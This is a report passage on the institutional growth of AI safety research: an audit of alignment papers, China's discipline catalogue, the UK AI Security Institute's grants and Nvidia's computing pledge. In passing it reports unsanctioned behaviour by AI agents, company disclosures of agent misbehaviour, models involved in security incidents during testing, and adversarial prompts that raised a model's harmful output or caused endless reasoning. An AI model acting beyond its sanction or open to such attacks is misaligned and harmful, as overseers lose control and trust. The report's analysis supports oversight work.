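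Navaie checked ten alignment papers against five simple criteria. Nine seriously discussed their limitations, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. Only one met the criterion for transparency, and only one met that for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim.

Navaie considers the last result the most important, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8% for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check, and infers that independent verification can't be common. But the criterion makes a low share hard to avoid, because a paper that announces a new finding can hardly cite a replication that other researchers haven't had the chance to attempt. A better test would be to count how often somebody repeated the experiment within two or three years. It would also help to apply the criteria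 to ordinary machine learning papers, which might do just as badly.

Navaie was also the only person who scored the ten papers, and calls the exercise a pilot. The full study will cover at least 30, with a second person scoring them independently. In a separate trial on eight papers, agreement between scorers was good (a kappa of 0.79, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). That means people can apply the full scoring scheme fairly consistently, but the trial was too small to show whether research that scores well is more likely to be right.

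No conference, funder or company appears to have adopted the code yet. Navaie expects adoption to be difficult, because whoever goes first is at a disadvantage. A laboratory that waits for an outside team to verify its results will publish later than its competitors, who may get the credit. A conference that requires verification may lose papers to one that doesn't. IASEAI could easily try the code on a few volunteers' papers, but 35 of the 92 papers it accepted in 2026 were already free to go elsewhere.

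## China: a state list of disciplines

Chinese universities need the state's permission to award graduate degrees, whereas British and American universities mostly decide for themselves which degrees to offer. The state grants this permission separately for each discipline in an official catalogue, so whether AI safety counts as a discipline in China is partly an administrative decision.

### How the catalogue works

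The Ministry of Education and the Academic Degrees Committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the current graduate catalogue, *研究生教育学科专业目录* (2022), which came into force in 2023. Its broad top-level categories, such as engineering and law, contain first-level disciplines, each about as broad as the subject of a typical Western department. First-level disciplines contain second-level subjects. For example, Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, divides computer science and technology, a first-level discipline in engineering, into second-level subjects such as computer architecture and data science.

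The first level matters most, because a university authorised to award degrees in a first-level discipline can create second-level subjects within it. A 106-page government list of the subjects that institutions had created by June 2024, *学位授予单位（不含军队单位）自主设置二级学科名单* (2025), includes weed science, forest fire prevention and AI law.

The rules published with the catalogue, *研究生教育学科专业目录管理办法*, set four conditions for a new first-level discipline. It must have its own object of study, theories and methods, and fairly clear boundaries with other disciplines. It should normally contain several second-level subjects. Academics must generally accept it, and a number of institutions must already have taught and researched it for some time, with a systematic curriculum and enough staff. Employers must have a steady need for a reasonable number of its graduates. AI safety would probably have most trouble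 with the first condition, since researchers disagree about whether the field includes AI ethics.

A new discipline starts as a pilot. Some universities can begin one on their own authority, and the Academic Degrees Committee can organise other pilots to meet a major national need. Once at least three universities have taken part and three cohorts have graduated, the universities can apply to add the discipline to the catalogue. Two-thirds of an expert panel must agree in a secret ballot, and then the committee decides. If three universities started three-year master's degrees in AI safety in 2027, their third cohort would graduate in 2032. The government revises this part of the catalogue every five years, and the next two revisions are due in 2027 and 2032.

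Undergraduate subjects can change faster because the ministry updates a separate list of majors every year, according to the Ministry of Education's *普通高等学校本科专业目录* (2025). The ministry controls which universities may offer the majors marked with a K, which mainly concern national security or special industries.

### Cyberspace security after 2015

The Academic Degrees Committee approved cyberspace security as a first-level discipline in 2015. It isn't clear who first asked for it. *Suggestions on cyber security talents cultivation* (December 2015) said it was important to work out the discipline's curriculum and how it differed from existing disciplines. American universities also opened computer science departments before there was agreement about the subject, but each university made that decision itself. The 2022 rules require a curriculum and clear boundaries first, so a new discipline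 might be harder to add to the list now.

Universities began offering degrees at different times after the discipline was approved. Fudan received permission to award master's degrees and doctorates in cyberspace security in March 2018. Universities were still adding the undergraduate major, which carries the K mark, years later. Beijing Jiaotong University got it in 2025, according to a list of newly approved majors on gov.cn.

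Some of the new units are large. Nankai University (2026), in Tianjin, recruits undergraduates to a College of Cryptology and Cyber Science, which has a ministry-recognised laboratory for the security of data and intelligent systems. A university in Wuhan that teaches only cybersecurity was due to admit its first students in autumn 2026 (Global Times, 2026). Such a university needs permanent teaching staff, which no AI safety centre in Britain or America has secured.

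It is harder to establish whether research improved. Nankai tells applicants that it was the sixth Chinese university to have published at all four of the leading international conferences on information security. This suggests that its researchers do good work by foreign standards, but a university is bound to choose flattering facts for its admissions guide. Nankai had also been running a joint programme in information security and law since 2006, nine years before the state recognised the discipline, and its researchers might have published at the same conferences if they had worked in a computer science department.

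Nine years after its official recognition, cyberspace security evidently still had no clear boundary. In June 2024, Nankai, Renmin and Beihang universities still had information security registered under the older arrangement, as a second-level subject within computer science. Changchun University had registered the security of internet culture, a subject far removed from cryptography, as a branch of cyberspace security.

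### AI safety in the catalogue

The 2022 graduate catalogue does not list AI safety as a first-level discipline, but it does list intelligent science and technology, which gives AI a place separate from computer science. In April 2026 a ministry official counted nearly 2,000 master's and doctoral programmes related to that discipline, according to Chen Quan in *教育部:智能科学与技术一级学科硕博士授权点已近2000个*.

A university could create AI safety as a second-level subject within intelligent science and technology, or within cyberspace security, without waiting for the next revision. By June 2024 no civilian institution in Beijing, Tianjin or the six provinces and regions from Hebei to Heilongjiang had done so, including Tsinghua and Peking universities. A university farther south may have one. Fudan had none in July 2026, although it had created a subject on the economics of ageing a month earlier. Fudan also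 lists anthropology and complex systems science as first-level disciplines, under codes which suggest that it set them up itself, so it could probably have created a subject in AI safety if it had wanted to.

The undergraduate list is changing quickly, but apparently without adding AI safety. The ministry approved 38 new majors in April 2026, and none of the 26 named in *今年新增本科专业都有哪些新动向* (Zhang Ying, 2026) is about AI safety. The 26 include embodied intelligence (AI for robots and other physical machines), business AI, art therapy and tai chi.

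So AI safety seems to have no official status under its own name. But Chinese uses the same term for "AI safety" and "AI security", and there is already a discipline for security.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses the word *anquan* for both "safety" and "security". In English, "safety" usually means protection from harm in general and "security" means protection from attackers, although people often mix them up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders *anquan* as "Safety/Security" in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a government think tank.

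*CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, in Ding's ChinAI newsletter, gives examples of what the word *anquan* covers. CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. Peking University researchers found that a question about the distance between two paths in a tree sent DeepSeek's R1 model into an endless chain of reasoning. An attacker could use that question to waste a company's computing power, but a student could also ask it innocently. English speakers might argue about which specialty should deal with the problem, while Chinese speakers would call it an *anquan* problem in both cases.

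This makes it easier for cybersecurity specialists to take on AI safety. At Xi'an Jiaotong University, for instance, one lecturer's *Teaching Information* lists a course on AI *anquan* and adversarial attacks in spring 2025 and spring 2026, alongside courses on network security and data security. Nankai's laboratory also combines data and intelligent systems. In Abbott's terms, an established discipline is using the students and professors it already has to extend its jurisdiction to a new technology.

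This has some advantages. Security researchers are used to looking for the worst thing a system can do, which is what Navaie wants from AI safety research. They can also test a chatbot against malicious users without the need for a new profession. But their training helps less with supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors, since there may be no attacker. A cybersecurity college that appointed a specialist in AI *anquan* would probably choose somebody who works on attacks, so China could have many professors of AI *anquan* but few of alignment.

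Anyone who counts Chinese posts or courses in "AI safety" should therefore check what each one covers. A search for the word *anquan* will return many in cybersecurity, but excluding everything that looks like cybersecurity will also remove some research that English speakers would call safety.

### Who does the research

Tsinghua University in Beijing is probably the most important centre. It was fifth in ETO's worldwide count of AI safety articles, 12% of which had authors at Chinese organisations. It also has a policy research unit, the Institute for AI International Governance. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that Tsinghua researchers worked with the company Ant Group on a security framework for OpenClaw, an AI agent whose risks had alarmed Chinese officials. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.)

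Shanghai AI Laboratory tests AI systems for dangerous properties and does technical research, but it isn't a university unit. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a comparison of Chinese bodies with foreign AI safety institutes, describes it as a government-backed research institution. CAICT, which also runs evaluations, is more directly part of the state because it belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is another government-backed research institution and brings together much of the city's technical AI community.

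Researchers at Peking University study particular models, such as R1. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, also known as the Beijing AI Safety Institute, is a research institute outside the universities. Despite the name, it is not China's equivalent of the UK government's institute. It has produced a tool for checking OpenClaw's security.

Until recently, these groups were a small community. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI and attributed a substantial share to 11 research groups.

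Much of the work is thus done outside universities, as it is in Britain and America. In China, however, a group outside a university could still train new researchers. The government's list of second-level subjects includes some created by state research institutes for railways, electric power and forestry, which award their own graduate degrees. The state could presumably give an AI laboratory the same power, which an independent nonprofit that had left Oxford couldn't expect.

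### A national institute that is a network

The China AI Safety and Development Association connects many of these bodies. They announced it in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit and described it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that its Chinese name means "network" rather than "association". It has a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and many of its leading staff have posts at the university.

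Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes it as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body. It interprets this as a sign that nobody is clearly in charge of AI safety among Chinese research institutions, and that the government may not have decided what it wants. An advantage of a network is that rival institutions can join without accepting one of them as their superior. But it can't offer researchers a career, because its members' salaries come from the universities and institutes that employ them.

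The title of Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, credits a group of experts with founding the institute. Its founding looks more like one of Frickel and Gross's intellectual movements than an order from above, even if the experts needed official approval. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, in July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a large event with strong support from the central government. The association did not need a catalogue entry for AI safety to host the session.

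### What official recognition can create

A ministry can open a subject at many universities at once, so the state can create the kind of job market that Abbott thinks disciplines depend on. In 2025 the ministry guided nine universities, including Zhejiang and Shanghai Jiao Tong, in planning a major in embodied intelligence, and it approved the major the following spring. If those universities need lecturers, they can hire one another's graduates.

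Chinese planners also have an answer to Abbott's objection that subjects built around problems don't last. Zhang Ying quotes the education researcher Zhang Nanxing, who says universities used to start with disciplines and then look for problems, and should now start with the problems the country needs solved. When the need passes, the ministry expects universities to close the programme. Chen Peng reports in *高校学科专业“新陈代谢”正在加速* that over two years universities added 3,715 undergraduate programmes and closed or suspended 6,638. Doctoral programmes seem much less likely to close. Universities added 1,064 and closed 27, though many of the new ones have only just started.

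A state can create posts and degrees by decision more easily than it can create agreed methods. China made national security studies a first-level discipline, and Fudan has awarded degrees in it under a permission dating from 2021. Huang and Wang (2025), in *“统筹发展和安全”牵引国家安全学学科建设*, argue that the discipline still needs to form a reasonably mature intellectual tradition and a scholarly community of its own. Huang is a professor and Wang a doctoral student in the field, so neither has much reason to play down its progress. AI safety researchers in Berkeley or on the Alignment Forum had such a tradition and community before anybody offered them a department.

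A Chinese committee also cannot grant authority abroad. Other governments left China out when they began linking their AI safety institutes into an international network, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the association as an attempt to be included. Those governments decide whom to invite to joint tests of AI models. They are likely to care less about the discipline in which a Chinese partner's members earned their doctorates than about whether they can trust it with sensitive results and whether it can represent the Chinese government.

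## The UK AI Security Institute as funder and employer

The UK government influences AI safety as an academic field mainly by funding research and hiring researchers, since British universities can offer degrees in the subject without its approval. It does both through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside government that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023 at the Bletchley Park summit. It was the first of its kind, and several other governments have since set up their own.

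### From safety to security

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at a security conference in Munich and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications. His examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They did not include biased lending, a typical subject of AI ethics. This was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, and a minister could do it in a speech, whereas a university would have to consult a department before renaming it.

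The institute's research seems to have changed less than its name. Kyle told parliament, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Letter AI Security Institute*, that some risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Within six months AISI had launched a fund for alignment research, which deals with the first kind of risk. Its staff also kept studying questions with little connection to national security, and reported in December 2025 that nearly 10% of people in Britain used chatbots and similar systems for emotional purposes every week.

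AISI's management moved closer to the security services. Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. AISI's American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. Both governments thus dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, while universities such as York were putting the word on doctoral certificates.

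### Hiring

According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Even in McAleese's 2025 count, it was much larger than any university group. AISI offers recruits plenty of computing power and priority access to the best models. Unlike FHI, it can also appoint computer scientists without needing a philosophy faculty's permission.

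When a researcher moves from Oxford to AISI, Oxford has one fewer person to supervise doctoral students. But some of AISI's staff came from companies and might never have considered a university job, so universities have lost fewer researchers to AISI than its size suggests.

In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been involved in security incidents during testing, and two days before the announcement, organisations around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. A university centre would have trouble raising this much money so quickly.

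In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed AISI and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly quotes Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, who expected such a reorganisation to take 12 months, long enough for three generations of the most advanced AI models. The extra £120 million suggests that AISI kept its political support. But in its first three years it had two names, two parent departments and at least three directors, counting Beaumont, whereas FHI had one director in 19 years.

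### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest grant scheme for outside researchers is the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. Applicants could ask for between £50,000 and £1 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and in February 2026 announced 60 winners. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, which makes an average of £450,000 per project. (If that total includes the £5 million of cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, or AWS, mentioned in Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), the average in cash is nearer £370,000.)

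This is a lot of money by the field's standards. The original fund was worth roughly $20 million, while Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such research, was spending about $12 million a year on technical alignment work, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. American public money was scarcer when Russell started CHAI. DARPA had given him only a twentieth of what Open Philanthropy did.

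Some of the Alignment Project's money comes from outside government. The British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, AWS, Schmidt Sciences, several investors and charities, and public bodies from Australia and Britain among the backers. Canadian public bodies also contribute. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total and nearly half of what the fund gained after its launch. At the average grant size, that pays for 12 of the 60 projects.

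### Who chooses the projects

AISI's researchers reviewed the short initial applications, then spent about four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its proposal. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. Advisers could not vote on proposals they had helped to improve, which reduced the risk of bias.

The companies' role in selecting projects is less clear. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* also allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* denies that the company's money influenced the selection and says it went to projects that reviewers had already vetted. The dates support this, because full applications were due in October 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. Anthropic and AWS joined at the start, so the same argument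 doesn't apply to them.

Seven expert advisers guide the fund's direction. Five are professors, among them Zico Kolter, who heads Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. The other two are from Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Another of the professors, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, also founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. AISI's rules required reviewers to consider conflicts of interest, and there is no sign that Bengio took part in the decision. But as with the editors of IASEAI's proceedings, it is hard to find advisers who know the subject and have no connection with the applicants.

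AISI probably influences academics more through its list of priority research areas than through individual decisions. A professor who wants a grant has a reason to choose a problem from the list, and can then discuss it with a government researcher every month. In Abbott's terms, AISI is claiming the right to define the problem while leaving much of the work to university departments.

### What the grants pay for

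Universities seem to have benefited considerably from the fund. AISI's announcement describes three projects, and only LawZero's is outside a university. It uses one AI component to propose hypotheses and another to check them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT lead the second project, studying what rules and incentives would make AI systems behave well, as economists do for employees or bidders. In the third, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

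Other winners have similar backgrounds. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports awards to professors in Stanford's department of management science and engineering. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, announced grants to two of its fellows, paid through Canada's own AI safety programme. These are established academics whose departments hired them for work other than AI safety. Three examples chosen by the funder and a few press releases can't establish the universities' exact share of the £27 million, but they suggest that the fund attracts good people from other disciplines. AISI intended this, and hopes for ideas from mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

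The grants are much less suited to creating posts in AI safety. The terms are in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025):

- Most projects should last between 6 and 24 months, and those funded directly by AISI only 4 to 6.
- A grant can pay a postdoc, or a doctoral student for the length of the project, but it isn't meant to cover a whole four-year PhD.
- The lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole period, which rules out most PhD students.
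- If the applicant moves to another university, the grant ends.

The last rule is particularly awkward for young researchers, who often have to move to get a permanent job. AISI also originally wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and one applicant pointed out that nobody can hire a postdoc in that time. AISI replied that applicants could allow time for recruitment. AISI pays monthly in arrears, so the university has to pay the salary first.

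If a professor costs a university roughly £130,000 a year in salary and overheads, a 30-year career costs about £4 million at today's prices. The £27 million for AISI's 60 projects, which last up to two years, could therefore have paid for about seven professors of AI safety for their whole careers. Funding short projects was reasonable if AISI expects the important problems to arrive soon. It is also less risky, since some of the seven professors would lose interest or turn out to be wrong. But the projects will leave universities with no permanent posts in AI safety.

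AISI's other schemes for outside researchers are smaller. Its first scheme supported 20 projects, including one at Oxford, on protecting society from AI failures. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, the Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as cyberattacks and misuse.

When the government announced the 60 alignment grants, it promised a second round for the summer of 2026. AISI now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Government grants are also soft money, so a postdoc who took a job on a one-year project hoping for a second grant is in much the same position as one whose donor has changed its mind.

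### Independence from the companies

One argument for public funding is that it lets academics study AI companies without depending on them. The Alignment Project offers some of this independence even though companies contribute to it. OpenAI's money goes into a common fund, so the company can't easily punish a professor for a paper the way Pfizer and Eli Lilly could punish the Hastings Center, although it could still decline to contribute next time.

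OpenAI argues that companies are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers should explore theories and unusual approaches that may matter if today's methods stop working. This division of labour is plausible, and theorists can do their part without anyone's permission, but it leaves companies to examine their own products.

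AISI is supposed to make up for that by testing models before their release, but it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, only for approved partners, and AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI had recently reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on an earlier model, Mythos 5, so one might suspect Anthropic of avoiding a critical examiner.

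That is unlikely, because AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their next models from foreign partners until American officials had tested them. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that autumn, so it had not lost all access.

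The American institute also relies on voluntary agreements. CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI as participants by May 2026. But the US government can put pressure on all five companies, while the British government has to ask them for access. A British academic who wants to examine the newest American models may therefore need the goodwill of both a company and a foreign government, whoever pays their salary.

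In October OpenAI and Anthropic both promised a new British organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, access to their models. This was a more encouraging sign for cooperation, but the access is meant to help defend against disease and doesn't oblige either company to let AISI test a model before release.

### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The government is putting £100 million into the AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Credits are worth less to a new organisation than cash because it can spend them only on the donor's products.

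Only part of this is AI safety. The lab will deal with biological threats that AI makes worse, such as a chatbot helping someone make a pathogen, but also with ordinary diseases.

The lab is relevant here because the government chose to put it outside the universities. It will be an independent nonprofit, with enough autonomy to work at the speed of a company, and it will recruit from universities and industry. Universities will be partners but not owners, and academics will sit on its scientific advisory committee. A minister who wants a laboratory running before the next outbreak, and knows what happened to FHI's Covid-19 forecasting project at Oxford, would be hard to persuade that a university is the right host.

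The government's new money for AI risks is going largely to bodies outside universities. AISI's extra £120 million and the lab's £100 million together come to eight times the Alignment Project's total funding, part of which went to nonprofits. Universities also get public money in other ways, including UKRI's funding for doctoral centres such as York's. Some of the new money may reach them through partnerships, or through a new centre in Manchester intended to develop AI talent, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). But a grant to a partner funds a project and can end with the partnership.

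### Would government jobs create a discipline?

People who favour such bodies can answer that a discipline needs employers. Computer science departments grew because companies wanted programmers, and students are more likely to take a doctorate in AI safety if they expect it to lead to a job. If AISI keeps 100 technical staff and each stays for four years, it will need 25 recruits a year, about twice the annual intake of York's doctoral centre. The Biosecurity Lab and the institutes in other countries will be recruiting too. Universities might then hire more people to train these recruits, and some AISI staff might later return as professors, with experience that few academics have.

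This is a good argument, and probably the best reason for universities to welcome AISI. Its weakness is that AISI doesn't have to recruit people with degrees in AI safety. It hires from AI companies and existing departments, and a computer scientist who is good at finding flaws in models will do very well there. Bioethics had the same difficulty with the jobs that regulation created. If AISI asked for a doctorate in safety, or even a recognised course in evaluation, that could do more for the discipline than another round of grants. But AISI has little reason to do this, because it would be turning away some excellent candidates.

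AISI has acquired much of the authority that a discipline would want. When Kyle wrote to parliament in 2025 about the dangers of AI models, he cited an international report led by Bengio, a university professor. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Burnham cited a letter from AISI when he warned another parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. AISI had told him that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Like the British lawyers in Abbott's study, British academics who want ministers to treat them as the authority on AI safety now compete with the state, in this case with a body that works in the prime minister's own office.

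## Nvidia's computing pledge and other company ties to university research

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips behind advanced AI, promised British researchers $250 million worth of computing for work on AI safety and security, which it plans to provide at $50 million a year for five years. The yearly amount, roughly £37 million, is more than the Alignment Project's entire fund. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* mentions as background that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed misbehaviour by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing and running a program.

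Part of the computing will go to BOLD, a lab led by Oxford, to SOFAIR, a lab led by University College London (UCL), and to research on robotics and safety engineering at Imperial College London. Nvidia intends most of the computing for other British researchers in safety and security, and did not say what share the three groups will receive.

### Who will allocate the computing

Nvidia will pay British cloud companies to give researchers access to its chips, but it had not yet settled on the companies, machines or commercial terms. It also did not say in its announcement who would choose the projects or how researchers could apply. AISI published rules for choosing among the Alignment Project's applicants, but Nvidia has published nothing comparable.

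Nvidia wants the research to cover secure agents, the security of open models (which anybody can download) and defences against real attacks. Researchers would build sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate an agent from the outside world, and write safety tests for others to use. Some would work with OpenShell and Sentry, Nvidia's software and reference design for running agents securely. An academic who found a serious flaw in OpenShell would have to publish it while relying on Nvidia for next year's computing. Nvidia would presumably want to know about the flaw but might prefer to be told privately.

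EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes the pledge as computing capacity rather than grant payments, so it can't cover salaries. A university still has to fund a postdoc to use the chips and a professor to supervise the postdoc. The pledge therefore doesn't directly add permanent posts, the first mark of a discipline.

### Two AI labs and a safety label

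BOLD and SOFAIR were four months old when Nvidia made its pledge, and safety had been a minor theme at their launch. The full headline of the UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* also lists making AI more reliable and easier to use. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, the call for proposals that led to both labs, set no research priorities except that the work had to be new and fundamental.

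BOLD (British Open-ended Learning and Discovery) has three lines of research, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026). It aims to find alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a neural network after its mistakes; to train AI systems that work with people, for example as "co-scientists"; and to build robots that can learn from little data. The university said that BOLD's systems should operate safely, but it listed a separate laboratory for AI safety research among Oxford's existing strengths.

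SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, wants to design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* lists robust reasoning, awareness of uncertainty and explainability as weaknesses of current systems that the lab hopes to address.

Some of this would count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which depends on whether a project aims to reduce harm from AI. A medical chatbot that could detect when its answers were unreliable would probably harm fewer patients. Cheaper training doesn't reduce harm in any obvious way, and might help more people build dangerous systems. SOFAIR is also developing an open frontier model as a testbed. Many safety researchers worry about open models because nobody can withdraw them once people have downloaded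 them, but others value them because their internal workings can be studied.

Because the gift is called safety research, anyone adding up British spending on AI safety will now include $250 million, even if part of it pays for robotics experiments that nobody would have put under that heading in June. The label also suits Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AI's capability and safety "must advance together", a view that serves the company's interests because it sells chips to everybody who works on capability.

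But the label could change what the labs do. Nvidia says it will dedicate the computing to the safety and security of agents, so a BOLD student who wants to use it has a reason to study how a robot fails as well as how fast it learns. Jakob Foerster, BOLD's director, welcomed the pledge and said that safety can no longer be an afterthought, which is close to Russell's argument about bridges. If AI researchers take this seriously, AI safety will gain people it would not have recruited through a programme like York's. However, someone would have to turn down proposals unrelated to safety, and Nvidia hasn't named anyone to do that.

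### Company money

The University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call* lists Nvidia among the lab's collaborators, and an Nvidia executive says the company had already provided grants, computing and engineering support to the teams involved. Two other companies, the entertainment business Iconic and the lender Lendable, are paying for doctoral students.

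The British government wanted such ties, and UKRI expected the labs to attract substantial money and resources from industry. The two labs can receive up to £60 million of public money over six years, but UKRI gave each only about £8 million at first and made the rest conditional on an assessment in autumn 2026. Applicants had to add partners by then, so Nvidia's pledge was well timed for both labs, whatever Nvidia's reasons. Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the review panel that helped choose the labs, according to the UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. Hadsell was well placed to judge whether a proposal duplicated work in industry, which UKRI wanted to avoid, but DeepMind also has an interest in what its possible competitors and future recruits work on.

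Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They could trace it for 149 people, of whom 77 (52%) had received money directly from big technology companies. Of the 33 in this group who had published on ethics or fairness, 19 (58%) had received such money. The 52% is probably too high, because professors are more likely to advertise a Google research award than the lack of one. Dividing the 77 by all the professors in the sample gives 29%, which is probably too low.

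Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies with tobacco companies, which funded academics to cast doubt on the evidence against smoking. The tobacco case shows that company money can corrupt a subject, but their figures can't show that technology companies' money has done so, because a professor may win a Google award for opinions they already held. The money is more likely to influence which topics researchers choose. Someone who has free chips will tend to think of experiments that need chips, and may never ask whether companies should deploy agents in hospitals at all.

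Nvidia's ties to these labs are more complicated than a donor buying agreeable research. BOLD aims to reduce the computing power AI needs, and SOFAIR aims to make AI run on ordinary machines. Success might reduce demand for Nvidia's most expensive chips, or increase total demand by making AI cheap enough for everybody to use. BOLD also has an agreement with AMD, Nvidia's main rival, under which AMD is exploring how to provide computing of its own. With two suppliers, the lab would depend less on the goodwill of either.

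Publicly funded computing is another protection. According to DSIT (2026), the government's former technology department, British researchers can use the AI Research Resource free of charge, and ministers have committed more than £1 billion to making it at least twenty times larger by 2030. UKRI's call guaranteed 2 million GPU-hours a year on this resource. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a graphics processor, the type of chip on which most AI runs. If a GPU-hour costs $2.50 to rent, Nvidia's $50 million would buy 20 million, ten times UKRI's annual guarantee. Public computing has conditions too, since the government can postpone a lab's work when it needs the machines in a national crisis.

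### How far $50 million goes

Companies have long had far more computing than universities. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Nvidia's pledge is very large by the standards of most university departments, but the staff of a single AI company could use it up quickly.

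OpenAI's researchers now hand a good deal of their work to AI agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) values the median researcher's use in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at customer prices. Over 220 working days that comes to $528,000 a year, so the pledged $50 million would cover about 95 such researchers. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, or about $5 million a year, and the pledge would cover only about ten people at that level.

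The two amounts measure different things. Nvidia is providing hardware, which academics can use to train models or run open ones, while OpenAI's figure is the list price of using finished models. OpenAI itself presumably pays much less than the list price, and the $2,400 does not include the chips its researchers need for their experiments.

Even so, 95 people is quite a lot in this field. McAleese counted 131 technical researchers in the world's university safety groups in 2025, so $50 million a year could give most of them as much help from agents as the median OpenAI researcher had in October. The same money might soon cover fewer of them. OpenAI put the median at just over $600 a day in mid-August, when $50 million a year would have covered nearly 380 people. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found similar growth across the company's researchers.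 A fixed amount of hardware will do more each year as models become more efficient, but a five-year pledge in dollars may still look small by 2031.

### Access to the models

More chips won't give academics deeper access to Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest models. Academics can usually query a commercial model as any customer can, but they can't normally inspect its internal computations, see what it was trained on or test it before release, which is what interpretability researchers and evaluators most want to do.

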